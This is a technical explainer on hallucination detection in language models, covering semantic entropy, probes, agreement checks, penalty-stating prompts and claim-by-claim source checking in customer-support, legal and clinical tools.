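A biography contains many facts, and two biographies of the same person will rarely agree on all of them. Resampling the next sentence doesn't help much, because one sample may describe the person's family and another their job. This variation reflects the order of the facts, not whether the model has learned them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each fact into questions with short answers:

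1. A model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original generator answers each question three times, given the text that came before the claim.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. It averages the entropy over the six questions to get the claim's risk score.

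If a biography gives a person's birthplace, a question might be "Where was she born?" If three new answers all name the town in the biography, the entropy is 0. If they name three other towns, the four answers form four groups and the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. Here the researchers checked entailment with DeBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5. Because DeBERTa misses slightly more entailments, they grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the entropy to the maximum.

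The researchers tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the system rejected up to the riskiest 20%. Beyond that, P(True) did slightly better, though a small difference on 150 claims is weak evidence. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of a claim.

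This version requires many more model calls. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so a biography with seven claims needs 126, plus the calls that extract claims, write questions and compare meanings.

### Errors that do not vary

The method can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then 0, as it is for a fact the model reliably gets right. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). Such mistakes can come from misconceptions in the training data or from faulty reasoning that the model applies every time.

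*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy separately on errors that were the same in every sample and errors that varied, using 15 samples per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, which is mostly worse than guessing. This is almost inevitable, because repeated errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary and can therefore look riskier.

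More worryingly, repeated errors made up a growing share of all errors as models grew. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. AUROC over all errors is the average of the values for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. If AUROC is 0.90 for varying errors and 0.45 for repeated ones, the overall figure is 0.79 when a quarter of errors are repeated, but 0.63 when 60% are.

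This may be why detectors based on agreement do worse on stronger models. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) found that the best of them had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an even lower AUROC for semantic entropy, 0.58, on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060).

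Later training can also reduce variation between answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain. Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often with reasoning switched on. Even among problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the matching rate rose in all nine comparisons, typically by about 12 percentage points. All this makes low entropy weaker evidence of a right answer than it was for the models in the *Nature* study.

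A different model may still expose an error that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

### The cost, and two cheaper substitutes

The *Nature* study used ten samples, but OATML considers about five enough and estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, including the comparisons. The number of comparisons grows when answers disagree, from nine for ten matching answers to 45 for ten different ones, and each comparison may require two entailment checks. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation was "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That seems right for a medical question, but much less so for a free chatbot with millions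 of users.

Fewer samples also miss more of the variation. If a model gives an answer other than its usual one 10% of the time, five samples will all contain the usual answer 59% of the time, and ten samples will 35% of the time.

#### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. Its input is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes at each token. They have the model answer a set of questions and save its hidden state near the end of each answer. They also sample ten answers per question, calculate their semantic entropy and label it high or low. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require the correct answers.

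Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. It can also work from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results. An application could use this to refuse a question without generating an answer.

In one check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although they had trained it without passages.

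The obvious alternative is a probe trained directly on whether answers are right or wrong. Both kinds of probe performed about equally well on questions like those in their training data. On new datasets, the entropy probes had an AUROC 2.2 to 10.5 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100), depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier than truth to read from a model's hidden state because uncertainty is a property of the model itself. The entropy probes were still less accurate than full semantic entropy, and they need access to hidden states, which companies that offer models only through an online service generally don't provide.

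#### Diversion decoding

Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, generate only two answers. The first comes from greedy decoding. The program then asks the question again, but replaces any word that would bring the second answer too close in meaning or spelling to the first with the next most probable option. If the program has to replace many words, the first answer is more likely to be right.

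Llama 2 kept naming Paris as the capital of France in other ways when "Paris" was blocked, including "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". But it switched from Mississippi to Utah after only two rejections when asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition.

A classifier computes a risk score from six measurements of this behaviour, such as the number of rejected tokens and how probable they were. Abdeen and colleagues trained it on 1,300 TriviaQA questions with known answers and tested it on 3,600 others.

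| | Diversion decoding | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | 0.747 | 0.719 |
| AUROC, Llama 2 13B | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Tokens generated, relative to one answer | 3.6 (median) | 10 |

The comparison favours diversion decoding in two ways. Its classifier learned from labelled questions in the same dataset as the test, while semantic entropy used no labels. Kossen and colleagues' results show that detectors trained on right and wrong answers can lose accuracy on new kinds of questions. The saving would also be smaller if semantic entropy used five samples, which OATML considers enough. Diversion decoding also needs token probabilities, and Abdeen and colleagues tested it only on short trivia answers from two models released in 2023. It could suit a developer who runs an open-weight model and has about a thousand labelled questions like those users ask, but whether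 it works on current models is unknown.

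## Answering only when two attempts agree: a test on four frontier models

Semantic entropy requires five to ten samples and a program that groups them by meaning. In a simpler check, the model answers the question twice, and the application withholds the answer if the two attempts disagree. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four frontier models in February 2026. They chose the check for its simplicity, not because it was the best available. They wanted to show that a method can remove many hallucinations and still make a model look worse on a leaderboard.

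### The procedure

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released with *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). One of them gives the full name of the politician Santa Anna, all thirteen words of it, and asks in which years he was vice president. For each question, the program did the following:

1. It asked the model the question twice, in separate runs.
2. It showed the same model the question and both answers, and asked whether the answers were consistent.
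3. If the model judged them consistent, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know".

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the results as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues measured how the models did without the check by averaging the scores of the same two answers, so luck in the sampling affects both sides of the comparison equally.

The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all on default settings. They came out in the second half of 2025, and newer models would very likely start with fewer errors. The GPT model may have been GPT-5.2, because the instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list it instead of GPT-5, with the same total cost to the cent.

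### What the check removed

Kalai and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its score with an error penalty of 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which for Gemini 3 Pro without the check is 71 − 43 = 28%.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
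|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remaining questions are abstentions. The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Opus 4.5. Opus had already declined a third of the questions without the check, probably including many on which its answers would have varied. It more often repeated the errors it still made, and two matching wrong answers pass the check and also produce zero semantic entropy.

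Every model also lost some right answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers and avoided 19 errors, which is 0.53 right answers lost for each error avoided. As in the worked example with 1,000 answers, this ratio is the break-even error penalty. If a right answer earns one point, Gemini does better with the check when each error loses more than 0.53 points.

At a high enough penalty, though, the application would do better still by answering nothing, which scores 0. With the check, Gemini gets 61 questions right and 9 wrong, so its score falls below zero once the penalty exceeds 61/9, or about 6.8.

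| Model | Wrong among delivered answers, before and after | Check beats a single answer above a penalty of | Silence beats the check above a penalty of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28%, 13% | 0.53 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 47%, 25% | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 29% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45%, 37% | 0.30 | 1.7 |

These figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. The 0.30 for Opus 4.5, for example, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The last column shows that if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, then even with the check, only Gemini is worth consulting on these questions.

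For both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check blocked about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. GPT-5's break-even penalty is less than half of Gemini's only because GPT-5 had many more wrong answers to remove, so a low penalty doesn't mean that the check is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The ratio of right answers lost to errors removed should rarely exceed 1. Suppose the model never declines and always judges consistency correctly. When one attempt is right and the other wrong, either is equally likely to come first, so the check loses a right answer as often as it removes an error. When the attempts give different wrong answers, the check removes an error and loses nothing. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, so its results can be split this way. Of the 19 errors removed, about 10 came from questions on which the other attempt was right, and about 9 from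 questions on which both attempts were wrong but different. Ignoring the cost of running it, the check should therefore benefit an application in which a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

The check takes three model calls instead of one. The experiment ran every question under five prompts and cost $2,779 in total, including $158 for grading. Each checked question cost roughly 0.7 cents with Opus 4.5 and 4.4 cents with Grok 4. An application can generate the two answers in parallel, but it needs both before it can compare them.

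### Why an accuracy score discourages the check

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, all four models score lower with the check. Grok 4 drops from 49% to 36% and gets no credit for the 32 errors it avoids per 100 questions. A developer who wants a high ranking would therefore leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general point that abstaining is never the best choice if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Abstaining always scores 0, while any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing a birthday. A random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions, guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

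Most of the scores that developers publish work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its grading instructions may favour guessing. A fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points out of 10, while an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a grader might well put "I don't know" in the lower group.

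The same team first made this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which called for changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Some benchmarks already reward abstention, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026). But a developer whose model abstains can do well on those and still lose more on the many benchmarks that count only right answers.

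It's hard to say how much of today's hallucination comes from these incentives. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one remedy, but not that developers rejected it for that reason or that models would hallucinate less if leaderboards changed.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. A benchmark with a closed rubric leaves this rule out. With an open rubric, the model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

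The penalty for a wrong answer determines when the model should answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, *t* is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% and loses an average of 0.2 at 70%.

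| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Under an equivalent rule, wrong answers lose no points and abstaining earns *t* points. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because they found it easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, answering makes sense only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. They report similar results from a small test that used penalties instead.

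The next table gives scores at a penalty of 1, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | One answer, penalty unstated | One answer, penalty stated | Check, penalty unstated | Check, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

For Grok 4 and Opus 4.5, stating the penalty helped about as much as the check and took one model call instead of three. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check helped more. Using both worked best for every model.

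The open rubric includes an instruction to always make a best guess when errors carry no penalty. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so Kalai and colleagues changed the last step of the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points for each model. The gain is small, in line with the finding that voting adds little on factual recall, but a developer no longer loses accuracy by adopting the method.

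Open rubrics can also change how models compare. Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right with no scoring information in the prompt and 46% when told to guess, which narrowed its gap to Grok 4 from 12 points to 3. Two smaller OpenAI models swapped places. With a closed rubric, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini led on accuracy by 21.8% to 20.2%, because it had been declining some questions it could answer.

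### Overconfidence at higher penalties

Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They still didn't abstain nearly enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had told the model to answer only if its chance of being right was above that level. At a penalty of 9, it means fewer than 90% were right. The models therefore either overestimated their chances or didn't apply the threshold to them, and the scores alone don't show which. The check improved the scores at both penalties.

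Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect real use, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be. This is less of a problem for an application than for a benchmark, because a developer who knows how harmful errors are can state the penalty for them in the instructions that accompany every question. Whether that works depends on how well models follow such instructions without further training.

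### What a prompt about incentives can do

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, gives the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many of them on obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, a second prompt made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

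| Model | Answered, plain question | Wrong among answers | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.3% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

These results imply that GPT-5 mini lost 0.28 right answers for each error removed, Gemini lost 0.36 and Llama lost 0.21. These rates are similar to the two-answer check's, but the prompt needs only one model call. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests trying a prompt first.

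A simpler prompt, with only an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, gave inconsistent results across models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did almost as well with it as with I-CALM, but GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. I-CALM didn't always beat a plain confidence filter. When Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM, 32.3% were wrong, a smaller share than under I-CALM.

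With the points removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68%, and 42% of its answers were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%. Just 26% of those answers were wrong, but it withheld many more correct answers.

But the models didn't treat the points as a scoring rule. With those points, answering beats abstaining only above 70% confidence, because at 70% the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as for abstaining. A model that followed the rule with accurate confidence would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong, and all three models got more than 30% wrong.

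This is clearer with more extreme rewards and penalties. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so the best policy was never to answer, and GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it could get right.

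Other researchers found that models responded even less to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same for 11 frontier models on maths, medical and science questions, with penalties of 1 to 100.

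The models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stakes rose, possibly because of the type of question. SimpleQA questions are about isolated facts, and models have had some training in declining such questions. An exam problem gives a model something to work through, and it usually ends up with an answer. The wording may also matter, since Kalai and colleagues mostly offered a reward for abstaining, which also changed GPT-5 mini's behavior in Zong and colleagues' test.

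Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the threshold. He gave Kalai and colleagues' rule to 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less.

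Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but it also barely changed with the stated threshold in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. These models are much weaker than the four in the *Nature* experiment, so the result may not carry over. Developers can still test a stated threshold before relying on it by running the same questions with 50% and then 90% in the prompt. They can then check whether the model declines more often at 90% and whether nine in ten of the answers it still gives are right.

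## Checking an answer against its source documents: a customer-support assistant

The methods so far use only what the model itself produces, such as extra samples, a second attempt or a decision to abstain. A customer-support assistant can usually use a better source, the company's written policies. The application can fetch the relevant policy, have the model answer from it, and then check that the policy supports the answer. The delivery company DoorDash has published a description of a similar system for its drivers. Tests of legal research tools suggest that fetching the policy is not enough and that the check is needed too.

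### Why retrieval is not enough

In 2023 and 2024, several sellers of legal research tools claimed that retrieval prevented hallucinations. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims by putting 202 questions to three tools that answer from legal databases. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. Most of the 202 were general research questions or depended on a particular place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

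The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
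| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches a much smaller collection, made up of articles by the company's own lawyers. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain an error.

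Some errors occurred because the search returned the wrong case. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real but obscure case, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. In other answers, the tools found relevant cases but misrepresented them. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law, citing the decision in which the state's Supreme Court struck it down. All these citations link to real cases, so LexisNexis's slogan could be narrowly true even when the answers were wrong.

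The study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August (LLRX, 2026, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*). Nobody seems to have rerun the same questions on the newer tools, but two later tests are fairly similar.

The first, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Stanford and shares one author, Daniel Ho, with the earlier study. It tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across all 50 US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would score 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. This task is harder and narrower than ordinary legal research, so the results don't show that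 the products got worse.

The second test had more encouraging results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT, which could search the web, on 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four did better overall than a group of lawyers working without AI. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and none of the market leaders took part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

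Newer models still add claims that their documents don't support. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight experimental systems, which combined two search methods with four generators, on questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They checked the answers claim by claim. With GPT-5 as the generator, between 8% and 36% of answers contained at least one claim that failed the check, depending on the search method and the body of law. About 60% of these answers contained only one.

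Even a low error rate per claim can leave many answers with at least one error. With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained an average of 18 claims. Only 1.5% of the claims failed, but 20% of the answers had at least one failure. If errors were independent, the expected share would be about 24%, since 1 − 0.985¹⁸ = 0.24.

False assumptions in a question make unsupported claims more likely. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. A lawyer wrote a further set of questions, including 26 about the GDPR that contained a false assumption. The same GPT-5 system made an unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to those 26, compared with 16% of its answers to general research questions from the same set.

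### Checking one claim at a time

A check against source documents usually has four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. The program finds the passage most relevant to each claim.
3. A grader decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
4. The application delivers the answer if every claim passes. Otherwise it blocks the answer, deletes or rewrites the failed claim, or has the generator try again.

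Semantic entropy also tests entailment, but in both directions, to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. Here the source only has to entail the answer. If a policy promises a refund "within 30 days, by bank transfer", an assistant can correctly tell the customer "within 30 days" and leave out the rest. Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan* that the result depends on how well the program splits the answer into claims and finds the evidence. If it fetches the wrong passage, even a perfect grader will reject a true claim.

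Suppose a driver arrives at a restaurant and finds it closed. The company's help article contains this passage: "If the restaurant is closed, take a photo of the entrance and report the problem in the app. You will receive half of the delivery pay." The assistant replies: "Photograph the entrance and report it in the app. You'll get half of the delivery pay. The money will arrive within 24 hours."

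| Claim | What the article contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver should photograph the entrance and report the problem in the app | The same instruction | Supported |
| The driver will get half of the delivery pay | The same amount | Supported |
| The money will arrive within 24 hours | Nothing about timing | Unsupported |

The simplest fix is to delete the third claim, which leaves a correct and useful reply. Blocking the whole reply would also discard two correct claims. If the model tried again, it might invent a different deadline. Rewriting the claim would work only if the company had a rule about timing and the program could find it. But if the reply had promised full pay instead of half, the grader would have found a contradiction, and the program could have corrected the amount from the article.

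Blocking a whole answer over one rejected claim becomes more wasteful as answers get longer. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. A correct answer with three claims has about a 6% chance of being blocked, but one with 18 claims has about a 30% chance. Deleting only the rejected claims avoids most of this loss, though it can leave gaps or remove a warning that the user needs.

### DoorDash's support assistant

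DoorDash's older automated support for its drivers, whom it calls Dashers, followed fixed paths and could resolve only a small share of problems quickly. The company also had a library of help articles, but drivers struggled to find the right one, and the articles were all in English. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the assistant that DoorDash built to answer drivers' questions from these articles. By September 2024 it was helping thousands of drivers a day.

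The assistant handles a message as follows:

1. A model condenses the conversation into a summary of the driver's problem.
2. The program searches past cases for similar problems and fetches the help articles that resolved them.
3. The generator writes a reply from the conversation, the summary and the articles.
4. A cheap check compares the reply with one stretch of an article after another and measures how similar they are in meaning.
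5. If the reply isn't similar enough, a grader model reads it alongside the articles and the conversation. The grader decides whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it follows company policy.
6. If the reply fails, the generator can try again, or the system can pass the driver to a human agent.

DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated checking model, but it slowed replies and used so many tokens that it was too expensive. With the two-stage check, the company pays for the grader only when the cheap check flags a reply. Even so, Jia and colleagues call the delay a notable drawback, because the driver has to wait while the system writes a reply, checks it and sometimes writes and checks another. Since relatively few replies fail, they suggest sending those to human agents instead of trying again.

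The similarity check is the weak point, because similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. In the example of the closed restaurant, "You'll get all of the delivery pay" differs from the article by about one word but would mean twice the money. The check may well score it as a close match, in which case the reply never reaches the grader. Jia and colleagues don't report how many errors get through this way. A developer could estimate the number by also sending the grader a random sample of the replies that pass the similarity check.

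According to DoorDash, the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. The company's post doesn't give the original error rate, the number of conversations or the way DoorDash counted hallucinations. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. Some of the reduction presumably comes from handing drivers to human agents, a form of abstention that is reasonable for a support service with agents available. The post also doesn't report how many correct replies the system blocked, so one can't calculate the error penalty at which the check becomes worthwhile.

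DoorDash also checks conversations after they end. Staff read thousands of transcripts and sorted the problems into five areas, including whether the system had found the right article and whether the reply was accurate. A second model now looks for these problems, and people review a random sample to keep its judgements in line with their own. These checks show the company which articles, searches or prompts to fix, though they come too late to help the driver in the conversation under review.

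A later redesign tried to prevent errors before the reply was written. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, found that the large amount of data in the support chatbot's prompt was causing it to misread fields and sometimes suggest policies that didn't exist. They replaced the raw event logs with a short, structured summary of the case, and tried dozens of versions.

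To compare the versions, the team had one model play the customer, using scenarios from real transcripts, while another judged whether the chatbot had hallucinated. They first adjusted judges of this kind until their verdicts matched human labels closely enough. They argue that a model can be a reliable judge even if it makes a poor support agent, because answering a single yes-or-no question is much easier than handling a whole conversation. The tests ran more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes.

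Warne and colleagues report 90% fewer hallucinations in these simulations and write that the result carried over to real conversations. This claim is separate from the 90% in 2024, and the two shouldn't be multiplied to give 99%. The test scenarios came from conversations that had gone wrong, and the team kept revising the system against them, so the improvement was probably larger there than in ordinary use. The post gives no figures for real conversations that would show how much larger.

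### A trained checker for clinical notes

A company can also train a model to check claims. Abridge makes software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation with a patient, so the main source document is the transcript. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (Abridge, 2025) describes a model that the company trained on more than 50,000 examples. Some came from public datasets for detecting hallucinations, and others were clinical examples with transcripts, health records and notes. For each claim in a draft, the model checks how well the conversation supports it and writes out its reasoning.

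Abridge uses five levels of support, because a note often contains reasonable conclusions that nobody stated aloud:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states the claim |
| Reasonable inference | Most doctors would confidently draw the same conclusion |
| Questionable inference | The claim is plausible, but so are other readings |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript points to the claim |
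| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with the claim |

If the doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, the note can reasonably mention diabetes even if neither uses the word. But if the patient reports chest pain and the note records that they have none, the note contradicts the transcript. Abridge separately rates how much harm an unsupported claim could do. A slightly wrong dose can be more dangerous than an obvious mistake, because the doctor is less likely to notice it.

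When the checker flags a claim, another automated system uses the checker's reasoning to correct the claim, delete it or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac, the checker flags the error, and the system changes the drug to Lexapro. The doctor then reviews the note and can click through to the evidence for each part.

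Abridge tested the checker on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, which includes claims that the company altered to make them unsupported. The checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o caught 82%. This suggests that special training helped, but the comparison favours Abridge, which built both the checker and the benchmark. GPT-4o also came out in 2024, so a current general-purpose model might do much better.

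More importantly, Abridge doesn't report how many true claims the checker flagged. A checker that flagged everything would catch 100% of the errors. Suppose a note has 40 claims, one of them unsupported, and the checker catches 97% of errors but also flags 5% of true claims. On average, it would raise about two false alarms for each error it caught. The step that dismisses false alarms would then matter as much as the checker, because it could also dismiss real errors. The 97% is a detection rate, and Abridge doesn't say how many errors remain in the notes after correction.

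### True claims that fail and false claims that pass

A source check flags true claims if the source is incomplete, and a company's help pages can have many gaps. Even a survey compiled by experts can. Afane and colleagues tested their legal research tool, STARA, on the questions about unemployment insurance and marked its answers against a survey that government lawyers spend six months compiling. By that standard, STARA had wrongly reported 181 provisions. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of these provisions existed and the lawyers had missed them. Correcting the survey raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

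How to handle an unsupported claim therefore depends on the application. A support assistant should probably drop any promise about pay that its articles don't contain, even if the promise happens to be true. But a doctor would be annoyed if the software removed "diabetes" from the note of a patient taking metformin. Separating unsupported claims from contradicted ones also helps, because contradicted claims are more often serious, but graders don't always distinguish them reliably. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 1.2% of claims were unsupported or contradicted and that 6.1% were contradicted. If they compared the claims with the same text, the two figures can't both be right, because the first should include the second.

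The opposite problem is a false claim that the source supports, such as the 30-day limit from the outdated returns policy described earlier. Lexis+ AI made a claim like this in an answer about abortion law. It cited a real case that had not been overturned, but the case described a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A grader that compared the answer only with the cited case would probably have approved it.

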